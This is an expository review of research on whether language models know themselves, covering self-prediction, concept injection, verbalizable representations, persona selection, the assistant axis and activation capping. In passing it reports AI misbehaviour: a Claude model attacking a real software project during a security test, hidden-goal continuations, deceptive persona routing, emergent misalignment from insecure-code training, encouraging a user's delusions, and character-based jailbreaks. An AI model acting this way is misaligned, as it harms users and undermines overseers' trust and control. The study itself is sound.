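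This result counts against temperature-guessing as an example of introspection, but it is weak evidence about introspection in general. Temperature changes only how the program picks a token from the probabilities the network has already computed, so the activations can reflect it only through the tokens chosen so far. A model could have excellent access to its activations and still fail this test, so tests of such access use other methods, such as concept injection.

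Song and colleagues' criterion for privileged access allows an outsider as much computation as the model uses. An outsider can therefore learn the second character of Llama's response by running Llama on the prompt, which takes about as much computation as asking Llama to predict it. Song and colleagues cite Binder's cross-prediction results as evidence of privileged access, but the results seem to fall short of this criterion. Self-prediction would be most useful where running the situation is expensive or dangerous, but many such situations involve long responses, for which Binder's models could not predict themselves.

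### Habits that nobody described

Fine-tuning can give a model a habit that the training examples don't describe. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of behaviour such as writing insecure code. The models could then describe what they had learned, with statements such as "The code I write is insecure". A study from February 2026 found that the self-descriptions of GPT-4.1 models shifted when researchers fine-tuned the models to be misaligned, and shifted again when they realigned them.

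A fixed description learned from published text could not change in this way, so the models' statements must depend on something that fine-tuning altered. This dependence does not require privileged access. Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest that the original training text may already have linked unsafe code with reports of writing it. Fine-tuning on insecure code could then make both the code and the reports more likely, without the model inferring one from the other. Researchers could test this by using a steering vector to suppress the model's tendency to write insecure code and checking whether its description of itself changes too.

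### Descriptions of AI assistants in general

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether developers could learn how a model behaves by asking it. They used nine evaluations, covering behaviour such as bias, sycophancy and lying under pressure. In the sycophancy evaluation, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure in each of many subjects, then checked whether the model could predict which subjects had higher rates.

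| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked the same about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, asked about itself and shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general and shown the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, shown the exact questions | 0.35 |
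| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The last two rows are averages over several models, which gives them an advantage by removing some noise. In a fairer comparison that used one model's answers at a time, the answers correlated only slightly more with that model's own behaviour than with other models' behaviour (a difference of 0.02). Self-reports from frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably more accurate than those of smaller models.

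On some evaluations, models behave so similarly that there is little specific to an individual model to predict. The two evaluations of whether agents follow a company's policies are more informative, because most of the reliable variation in them is specific to the model. On these, models' answers about themselves predicted their behaviour better than their answers about AI agents in general, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.22 compared with −0.09 and 0.02. However, other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour about as well or better (0.24 and 0.21). The models also saw only the start of each long interaction, so even one with good self-knowledge might have struggled to predict what it would do.

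The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. Models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it behaved before the training.

### Whether a different prompt would change the answer

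A model might also know what its answers depend on. Zeng, Assis and Wang tested this in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026). They ran a prompt and an edited version several times each and recorded whether the model's usual answer changed. Separately, they showed the model both versions and asked whether its answer would change. In one arithmetic problem, adding a misleading fact to the prompt changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models predicted that the added fact would make no difference.

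Claude Opus 4.7 made the opposite mistake on another problem, when it named an instruction it had ignored as the biggest influence on its answer. The problem asked how many hours two people would need for a 360-piece puzzle if together they placed six pieces a minute, and told the model to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. The model gave the correct number of hours, "1", every time. Removing the instruction to give a smaller number did not change the answer, while removing the request for hours usually changed it to 60. The model's explanation would suit an assistant that had followed the instruction.

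The benchmark has nine kinds of question, including how often a model would use a certain feature in its code and how likely it is to answer correctly. Zeng and colleagues define a model's *skill* as its score minus the score of a simple rule, such as always predicting the most common outcome. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147.

The skill score of 0.147 is compared with a maximum of 1, but the highest achievable score is often much lower. If edits change a model's answer in only 5% of cases, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time, so even perfect self-prediction would score only 0.05. This score shows that the model has some knowledge of how it responds to particular prompts, but 0.147 doesn't mean it achieved only 15% of what was possible.

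Reinforcement learning that rewards correct predictions raised average skill in three families of models, and some of the improvement carried over to kinds of questions not used in training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) similarly reports that models trained to predict the effects of prompt edits also became better at judging whether removing a hint would change their answer.

These gains do not necessarily come from privileged access. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models to predict each other's behaviour as well as their own, and Qwen predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself. They did find an advantage for self-prediction on one kind of question when they paired Qwen with GPT-OSS-20B. A developer who wants to know how a prompt edit will change a model's behaviour may therefore get a better answer from a more capable model than from the model itself.

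### Judging an action and carrying it out

A model may also act against its own judgement. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, an analysis that followed an attack by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a real software project during a security test. When researchers replayed the scenario, the model carried out the attack, although it often judged that such an attack would be harmful when asked separately. A model could correctly judge the attack harmful and also correctly predict that it would carry it out, so this gap between judgement and conduct is not a failed self-prediction.

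## Whether models can report their internal states

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, used concept injection on nine Claude models to test whether models can also report their current activations.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey first made a steering vector for each of 50 words, such as "dust", "trumpets" and "secrecy". For "dust", the prompt was "Tell me about dust", and Lindsey recorded the activations **h**(dust) at the last token before the model's answer. Subtracting the average **h̄** for 100 other words leaves what is specific to dust:

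**v** = **h**(dust) − **h̄**.

In the test itself, Lindsey added this vector to the activations **h** at the same layer, multiplied by a strength α:

**h** → **h** + α**v**.

Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its "mind" and would do so on half of the trials. Lindsey then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before this question and continued while the model answered. Lindsey tested injection strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers throughout the network, with 50 trials for each combination, and also ran control trials with no injection.

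Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. To succeed, the model had to answer coherently, say that there was an injected thought and name the right concept. It could not name the concept before reporting the thought. In one failure, the model denied noticing anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. It could have inferred the injection from reading what it had just written.

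### How often the models noticed

| Claude models | Successes at the best layer and strength | False alarms in sham trials |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | About 20% | 0 in 100 |
| Seven other released models | Lower | 0 in 100 |
| Variants trained to avoid refusals | Clearly above false alarms in three of them | Sometimes frequent |
| Models without assistant training | No higher than false alarms | Fairly frequent |

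Twenty percent of 50 trials is only about ten successes, so the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. Picking the best of many layers and strengths also tends to overstate a result, but Opus 4.1 still scored 18% in a later run with a slightly different prompt. There were no false alarms in 100 trials, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3% and the successes were not lucky guesses.

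The effect appeared only in a narrow range. The model usually missed weak injections and detected those at strengths 2 and 4 most often. At higher strengths, the injected concept dominated its writing. Under a strong "vegetables" vector, for instance, the model wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me". In Opus 4.1, success peaked sharply at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. The model was best at detecting abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

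An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injections did not make the models say yes more often. Another possibility is that the vector makes the model more likely to mention the concept, and claiming to detect an injection is the easiest way to do so. The prompt that produced the 18% result therefore invited the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected concept without claiming detection.

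The model did worse when the experiment was not explained to it. Asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", it said yes 42% of the time with a concept injected and 20% of the time without, but only two of 50 answers gave any sign that it recognised the concept.

In another experiment, which didn't ask the model to look for injected thoughts, Lindsey asked for the word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey added the "bread" vector while the model was reading the sentence, it more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Adding the vector after the word had appeared did not have this effect, so the model's judgement depended partly on its earlier activations and not just on rereading the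 conversation. The effect was strongest at a layer only slightly past the middle of the network, so it probably uses a different mechanism from the detection of injected thoughts.

### Noticing something without knowing what

Naming the right concept is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model steered towards dust tends to talk about dust anyway. As Lindsey acknowledges, the thing to explain is how the model notices that something is wrong. It can do this even when the injected vector has no known meaning. Opus 4.1 reported a thought in nine of 100 trials with strong random vectors. For these and other meaningless vectors, it gave words such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", which followed no pattern.

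Later work on other models shows more clearly that they can detect an anomaly without being able to identify it reliably. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), Lederman and Mahowald found that models in this position fall back on common words such as "apple". "Apple" was also one of the two most frequent false alarms in a variant of Opus 4, along with "elephant".

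Macar and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism in Gemma-3-27B and found a circuit, spread over many parts of the network, that detects anomalies. Adding a single learned vector, the same for every concept, raised reports of injection by about 75% for concepts not used to train the vector, while leaving the underlying computation largely intact. The model evidently had information it was not reporting.

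A low detection rate can therefore reflect caution as well as ignorance. In signal detection theory, an observer says yes when some internal signal passes a threshold, and the quality of the signal is

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. A model with 20% hits and 0.5% false alarms has a *d′* of about 1.7. If it lowered its threshold until it raised false alarms 5% of the time, its hit rate would rise to about 54%, with no better access to its activations. Developers influence this threshold when they train a model to be an assistant, which makes it hard to compare models by their hit rates alone.

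Researchers outside Anthropic have reproduced the basic effect. Theia Vogel reported finding it in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B after adjusting the prompt. Rivera and Africa fine-tuned a Qwen model of the same size to detect steering, and it identified 95.5% of injections with no false positives. Such training shows that the information is available to the model, but it may build a new detector for steering without making the model any better at reporting its other states.

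### Edited activations and odd prompts

Singh and colleagues tested whether models detect changes to their activations specifically or anything unusual. They added a third kind of trial, the "gaslight" condition, which leaves the activations untouched but adds lines such as "You can't stop thinking about poetry" to the prompt. If a model specifically detects edited activations, it should tell these trials apart from injection trials.

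The first test let models choose only between "injected thought" and "nothing". Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B behaved much like Claude, with few false alarms and some successful detections, but they also labelled gaslight trials as injections. Qwen-2.5-72B almost never reported anything. A second test added "prompt manipulation" as a third choice, and none of the three models reliably told the two interventions apart. Llama performed near chance and mostly answered "injected thought", Gemma mostly answered "nothing", and Qwen chose either intervention at most 7.7% of the time.

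The mistakes with two choices are understandable, because a model that has just read that it can't stop thinking about poetry has no better option than "injected thought". The failure with three choices is more informative, but not only about introspection. The gaslight lines are in the prompt, so a reader with no access to activations could pick out those trials. Models that can't do even this may have misunderstood the task or have a strong bias towards one answer.

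The edits also came much earlier in the network than Lindsey's. The best results for Llama and Qwen came from layer 2 of about 80, and those for Gemma from layers 2 and 8. In such early layers, the residual stream contains little besides the current token, so an edit there may be almost the same as changing the text. The researchers also tried later layers, but they scaled the Llama and Qwen vectors to a fixed length. Activations usually grow through a network, so the later edits to those two models may have been too weak to detect.

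Singh and colleagues' results are a good reason to doubt that the open models specifically detect edits to their activations. But the researchers could not edit Claude's activations, which only Anthropic can access, so Claude's performance on the three-way test is unknown.

### Biofeedback without looking inside

Ji-An and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can monitor their own activations. They adapted a method from biofeedback, in which people watch a reading of their own heart rate or brain activity and learn to control it. They chose a direction in a model's activations, measured how far each of several hundred sentences lay along it, and used the measurements to divide the sentences into two groups. The model saw sentences with their group labels and had to label new ones. Because the labels came from the model's own activations, the researchers took success as evidence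 that it could monitor them.

But a model might manage this just by understanding the sentences. In one version, the direction came from a probe trained to separate ethical from unethical behaviour, using pairs such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" and the same sentence with "hated" instead of "loved". A model can label these without using the probe's direction. Singh and colleagues therefore trained the probe on randomly shuffled labels, so that its direction no longer corresponded to ethics, and used the probe to label new sentences. On these labels, two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, scored close to what they would have got by always giving the more common label.

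In another version, the labels came from the direction along which the activations varied most. Classifiers that saw only the word vectors, before any layer had processed them, did about as well as the models on these labels.

The researchers got similar results for a task by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026). A prompt contradicts something the model knows, for instance by claiming that Rome is the capital of France. The model then has to predict whether "Paris", or in a separate test "Rome", has a low, medium or high presence in its activations. The classifier sees only the input vectors for "France" and "Rome". On test sets where guessing would score 33%, the results were:

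| Prediction | Model, from examples in its prompt | Classifier, from two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, known answer | 47% | 49% |
| Llama 3 70B, contradicting answer | 39% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 27B, known answer | 45% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B, contradicting answer | 41% | 50% |

The classifier learned from 450 cases and the model from 30, so the comparison favours the classifier. Still, the names alone contain enough information for a classifier to match the model's scores.

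The relabelling test needs a ceiling like the one Garg calculated for probes. The smaller Llama's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and a few hundred examples may not be enough to learn an arbitrary direction in it, even for a classifier that sees every activation. Singh and colleagues do not report how well such a classifier would do. If it also scored near chance, the models' failure would not be evidence for or against introspection.

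The formal version of their argument has a flaw as well. They use mutual information, *I*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an input *t*, activations *h* and label *y*, they require *I*(*t*; *y*) to be low and *I*(*h*; *y*) to be high. But in biofeedback the weights are fixed, so the input determines the activations and the activations determine the label. Therefore

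*I*(*t*; *y*) = *I*(*h*; *y*) = *H*(*y*),

where *H*(*y*) is the total uncertainty about the label. With two equally common labels, both quantities are exactly 1 bit, and no biofeedback task can meet the requirement. What matters in practice is how easily an outsider without the weights can learn to predict the label. Concept injection does meet the literal requirement, because the text is the same whether or not the researcher adds a vector.

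Examples in the prompt can also pull a model's self-reports towards the wrong answer when they come from a different intervention (Konrad, 2026). We would expect this if models were learning a pattern from the examples instead of reporting on their activations.

### Whether introspection needs a second process

Singh and colleagues raise a more basic objection that would remain even if a model passed all these tests. Every computation in a language model works on activations. When a model labels a film review as positive, it reads its own activations for sentiment, and nobody calls that introspection. They argue that real introspection must be *second-order*, meaning that one process takes another of the system's computations as its object. In people, the second-order process can fail while the first-order one succeeds. For example, someone may answer a question correctly but badly misjudge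 how likely the answer is to be right. On this view, behavioural tests cannot establish that a model has a second-order process. Researchers would have to find a separate mechanism for it, for instance by disrupting a model's reports about a task without affecting how it performs the task.

They are right that very different mechanisms could produce the same reports, and Lindsey concedes that the injection experiments do not directly demonstrate a representation of the state itself. But one of their requirements seems too strict. They say second-order processing requires, at a minimum, the ability to tell an injection from a prompt manipulation, yet they add in a footnote that some prompts would very likely produce activations similar to an injection's. If the activations are the same, even a perfect introspector could not tell the two apart. A person can correctly report a headache without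 knowing whether dehydration or stress caused it, and a model that reported unusually strong activity for "poetry" would be right whether an injection or a prompt caused it. The three-way test measures knowledge of a state's cause, although Lindsey invited this test by asking about an "injected thought".

The boundary of first-order processing is also unclear. Macar's circuit takes activations as input and detects when they are anomalous. Singh and colleagues regard this as compatible with ordinary first-order detection, but it could also count as a simple form of monitoring. It is fair to ask for evidence of a second-order process from anyone who claims that models introspect as people are thought to. But a self-model, as defined at the beginning, only needs to match the model's state and contribute to its output, so it doesn't require a separate mechanism.

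### Training a sense of position

Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, avoids the dispute by asking models about mechanical facts. Proprioception is the sense that tells people where their limbs are. Geiping tests for an equivalent in *mixture of experts* models, in which each layer has many small subnetworks and a router sends each token to a few of them. A typical question is which expert layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat" earlier in the conversation. The answer never appears in the text, but researchers can look it up.

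Geiping trained models to answer 12 kinds of question. Training changes the weights, which can change the right answers, so Geiping took each answer from the same run in which the network was trained on it. The table compares an 8-billion-parameter model with a lookup table that gives the most common answer for the same token and question.

| Question | Lookup table | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
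| Which expert ranked first? | 19.0% | 62.8% |
| Which token was the strongest prediction that didn't come next? | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| How spread out was the prediction? | 21.8% | 53.8% |
| What probability did the actual next token get? | 26.3% | 36.1% |
| What share of the routing weight did the top expert get? | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| At which layer did the final prediction settle? | 40.2% | 42.1% |

A model trained only on the first question reached 70.5%. It was right in 62.5% of the cases the lookup table got wrong, so it had learned more than which expert usually handles each word. But it might have learned to infer the expert from the surrounding text. A second model trained on the same questions and answers would be a fairer comparison, because it could use the context too.

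Geiping also requires a report to change when the state changes but the text does not. Tiny rounding differences provide a natural test because they can change which of two nearly tied experts ranks first. The trained model usually named one of the two, but did no better than chance at identifying which ranked first. When Geiping changed the routing by hand, the model remained above chance except when a completely random expert was ranked first. A random expert is also the one that can't be predicted from the text, so these results leave open whether the model reads its routing or infers it from the text. The model may also have failed in that case because the random replacement damaged the processing it needed to answer.

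### The words a model is ready to say

In all these experiments, the researchers chose a state and checked whether the model could report it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the representations that a model could put into words, then tested what else the model used them for. Anthropic published the study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in July. It mainly examined Claude Sonnet 4.5.

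Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change to the activations at one layer would affect the final layer, both at the current token and at later ones. In a single text, this effect would depend heavily on what the text happened to be about, so they average it over 1,000 texts:

*J* = average of ∂**h**(final) / ∂**h**(layer).

Multiplying activations by *J* gives a rough estimate of their effect on the final layer, and the model's output step then turns that estimate into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activations make the model more likely to produce, now or later. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

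Each word also has its own direction in the model's activations, which the researchers can edit. If the activations have a strength of 5 along "France" and 1 along "China", a swap changes the strengths to 1 and 5 and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 legs to 6. A single swap of "France" for "China" changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent, so several computations must use the same direction.

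Such swaps often failed. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the edit was twice as strong. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The lens has directions only for words that are single tokens, so it may miss some relevant representations.

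Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether any representation of a concept would have the same effect as these directions. They split concept vectors like Lindsey's into a part made up of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. When they had the model think of, say, a sport and then name it, swapping the lens parts put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainders, scaled to the same size.

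In another version of the injected-thought test, the researchers began the model's answer with a claim to have detected something. Without an injection, the model's most likely next word was "elephant". With an injection, the model named the injected concept in most trials. Because the researchers supplied the claim of detection, this version tests only whether a model can name a thought, not whether it notices one.

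A further experiment comes close to providing the evidence that Singh and colleagues ask for. The researchers found a small group of attention heads, 1% of those in the relevant layers, that pass lens directions from one token to later ones. Switching these heads off reduced reports of an injected concept from 54% to 9%, but changed the model's top prediction at only 5% of tokens in ordinary text. Switching off random heads did not reduce the reports. However, the heads in this group carry all kinds of content that the model may need later, so they are not a dedicated system for self-monitoring.

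### What stays out of reach

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) takes its framework from global workspace theory, a theory of the human brain. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in parallel, and information becomes consciously accessible when a shared workspace makes it available to all of them. The paper contrasts an image that pops into a person's head with the circuits that adjust posture and breathing, which people usually don't notice.

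A test with Spanish passages that didn't name their language shows a similar division in Claude. The researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's activations while it read a question about the passage.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
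| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway | Yes | Yes |

The last two tasks also depend on the language of the passage, but the model must get that information in another way. After the swap, it reported the wrong language while still producing fluent Spanish. An edit can therefore make a self-report wrong without changing the behaviour it describes.

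Some information does not appear in the lens until a question requires it. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked how long the lines were, it answered "46", and numbers appeared at 20 points in the text. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65" but did not move the line breaks. The model may be able to report much of what it computes in this way, but only if someone asks the right question.

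The lens directions accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations. Much of the rest concerns grammar and bookkeeping. The researchers caution that the model might also carry out well-practised bad behaviour through directions their lens can't read.

Models' descriptions of their own experience need the same caution. When the researchers removed the strongest lens directions from some of the middle layers, Claude described its stream of consciousness in flat, mechanical language, but it described a person waiting for bad news in much the same way. The directions evidently support writing about experience in general, so the change is not evidence that Claude's accounts of its own experience are accurate.

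Most outside assessment so far has been commentary. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see several close similarities to the human brain's workspace. They wrote after several rounds of discussion with Lindsey, and Anthropic revised the study partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is not an independent replication. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, points out that Anthropic had already traced hidden reasoning steps and planned rhymes in an earlier Claude model. Outsiders can inspect the lens's output for several open models online, but the main editing experiments used Claude, whose activations only Anthropic can edit.

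## How a model represents the assistant it plays

When a chatbot writes "I", the word usually refers to a helpful AI assistant with a name, a manner and a set of values. The model's internal representation of this character can be a self-model even if the model cannot report anything about its own activations.

### One character among many

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that language models learn to play characters in general before they learn to play an assistant. During pretraining, a model predicts text by and about a huge range of people, fictional characters and machines. To continue a story in which David secretly wants the job his friend Linda is applying for, it has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Later training on dialogues between a user and an assistant selects one character and refines it.

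The proposal explains some odd behaviour. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors", as a human author would. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock goal in stories about AI takeover. Assistant training seems unlikely to have rewarded that goal.

It also accounts for a surprising effect of narrow fine-tuning. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to put security flaws into code without telling the user. The model then gave hostile or otherwise misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. According to Marks and colleagues, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. In an idealised version, training on answer *y* to request *x* changes the weight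 of each possible character *c* like this:

new weight of *c* ∝ old weight of *c* × *P*(*y* | *x*, *c*).

Suppose a conscientious character has a weight of 95% and would write insecure code 1% of the time, while a malicious one has a weight of 5% and would do so 50% of the time. One insecure answer raises the malicious character's weight to 0.025/(0.025 + 0.0095), or about 72%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would have written it and the weights would stay the same. This is consistent with experiments in which models trained on the same code do not become broadly misaligned when the prompts request the flaws. Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to say that training only reweights existing characters, because assistant training also creates some features that the pretrained model lacks.

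### Directions for traits

In Anthropic's 2025 work on *persona vectors*, Chen, Lindsey and colleagues looked for directions in the activations of two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, that correspond to traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses a similar method for altruism in a Qwen model of similar size. The model gives both an altruistic and a selfish answer to each question, and a second model rates each answer's altruism from 0 to 100. The researchers keep the pairs in which one answer scores at least 50 and the other less than 50. The persona vector is the difference between the activations for the two answers, averaged over these pairs, much like the truth direction that Marks and Tegmark found.

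*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers can monitor a trait by measuring activations along its vector, or suppress it by subtracting the vector. Chen and colleagues found that prompts, examples and fine-tuning all shifted a model along the same vectors. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) suggests that training on insecure code has broad effects because moving the model along an existing "evil" direction reduces the training error faster than learning the narrow habit alone.

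### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters instead of single traits. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, while answering the same 240 questions. They averaged the activations for each role, then looked for the directions along which these averages differed most.

The main direction was nearly the same in all three models, and its ordering of the roles correlated above 0.92 between them. Evaluators and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at the other. The default assistant was only 3% of the range from the nearest end, compared with at least 27% on each of the next nine directions, so the main direction seems to measure how much a character resembles the assistant. Lu and colleagues calculated the *assistant axis* itself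 by subtracting the average of the fully played roles from the average for the default assistant.

Steering along the axis changed what the models said about themselves. When Qwen was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. Steered away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

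Some of this structure exists before assistant training. Lu and colleagues added the axis to pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". The completions then described therapists and consultants more often and mentioned religious purposes less often. The axis apparently begins as a direction for helpful people and becomes associated with AI later.

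Lindsey worked on the persona vectors, the axis and the account they support, so evidence from other groups is useful. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors taken from early in pretraining could still steer the finished assistant. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), probes for emotion worked as well on pretrained models as on their assistant versions. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) added material about a desired character from the start of pretraining. By the end of pretraining, this had made no clear difference on a test of the character's values (52.1% against 49.3%), and most of the benefit appeared only after assistant training. This is what we would expect if assistant training selects a character that pretraining made available.

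Marks and colleagues point out that this evidence may be biased. If features inherited from pretraining are easier to interpret than features created later, researchers would tend to find the ones that support the account.

### Whether anything stands behind the character

Even if the assistant is a character, something else might have goals of its own. Marks and colleagues leave several possibilities open:

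| View | What is behind the assistant | Whether understanding the assistant is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | A simulator with no goals | Yes |
| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses which character to play | Not always |
| Actor | Another humanlike character playing the assistant | Only if the actor plays the part faithfully |
| Narrative | A story that may lead the assistant somewhere it did not intend to go | No |
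| Shoggoth (named after a fictional monster) | An alien agent that uses the assistant as a mask | No |

A router that switches between characters could deceive users without any character lying. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a character who lies, or its router could learn to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the subject comes up.

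One experiment counts against the simplest version of the operating-system view. A user's message tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it will get a harmless probability problem if a coin lands heads and a request for help with mass poisoning if it lands tails. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue it rather than reply as the assistant. The model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%, and the preference remained when the researchers swapped the sides of the coin and used other tasks. The pretrained version typically gave the two outcomes close to even probabilities. So the assistant's preferences affect text that the assistant is not supposed to be writing. A shoggoth with the same preferences would explain this, but so would a simulator in which the assistant's traits affect everything it writes.

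Some of the default assistant's traits seem to persist when a model plays other characters on request. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) compared Gemma-3-4B as the default assistant, as four assigned characters (a janitor, a teacher, a robot and a dog) and as an author of stories, using sparse autoencoders, the method that found the signals for familiar names. A feature that makes the model comfort the user was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for every assigned character, including the dog. In stories, features of this kind were active in at most 2.2% of samples. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, since the story requests contained no emotional user to comfort. But the prompts do not explain why strengthening most of these features also changed the assigned characters and not the story characters.

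### How far conversations move the character

Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. During coding and writing tasks, the three models moved slightly along the axis but stayed within the assistant's usual range. In therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness, they finished at much lower values, at the other end of the axis.

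Moving away from the assistant makes a model more likely to behave harmfully, but does not determine whether it will. Distance from the assistant on one turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers on the next, at 0.39 to 0.52. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. In one simulated conversation, Qwen told a user whose family was worried about the user's beliefs, "You're not losing touch with reality."

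The user's latest message predicted the model's position well (*R*² of 0.53 to 0.77) but predicted the change since its previous answer poorly (0.10). A model that simply responded to each message would produce this pattern if consecutive messages were fairly similar, so "drift" may not be a gradual slide. The user's emotion can also have an immediate effect. Danilov and colleagues found a feature that is normally active when Gemma plays a character and rarely active when it answers as the assistant (4.3% of samples). It was active in 23% of samples with stressed users and 16% with angry ones. Gemma made the switch at once, while a Llama model made it over several turns.

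A model can drift from a character assigned by a prompt simply because the conversation is long. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which Llama-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds. One proposed cause, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), is that the model attends less to its original instructions as the conversation grows.

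Long coding sessions give a less clear result. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models excerpts from a real session of 1,242 turns, then asked unrelated questions, such as which programming language they liked best. Models typically said they had no preferences after meaningless filler of the same length, but might answer "Python" after the real session. A judge model rated how assistant-like the answers were on a scale from 0 to 3. The real session changed the score by at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell by 0.83, while Opus 4.1's hardly changed. In tests added in September, Opus 5's score fell by 1.20 and GPT-6's hardly changed.

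The shift was present early in the sessions and did not grow. Excerpts from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, and answers to direct questions about identity stayed almost the same. Across 57 sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, the main judge found an average fall of 0.165, but five judges disagreed on whether there was a fall or a rise, and their combined estimate was about 1% of the scale. The change may mainly be in the model's willingness to state a preference, which the scoring counts as a departure from the assistant.

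### Keeping the model near the assistant

Lu and colleagues also tested whether limiting movement along the axis prevents harm. Their method, *activation capping*, sets a minimum value τ for the activations **h** along the axis **v** (a direction of length 1):

**h** → **h** − **v** · min(**h** · **v** − τ, 0).

If τ is 5, the formula adds 2 along the axis when the current value is 3 and changes nothing when it is 7. The researchers applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with τ near the assistant's average.

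They tested capping on jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, in this case by assigning it a character likely to comply. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time in the three models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same questions were asked directly. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. At that rate, a jailbreak that had worked 80% of the time would still work about a third of the time. The researchers chose the best settings using these same jailbreaks, so the reduction might be smaller on new ones.

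In replays of the simulated conversations, the capped models stopped encouraging delusions and recognised signs of suicidal distress that the uncapped ones had missed. There were only a handful of examples, and the replayed users could not react to the new answers.

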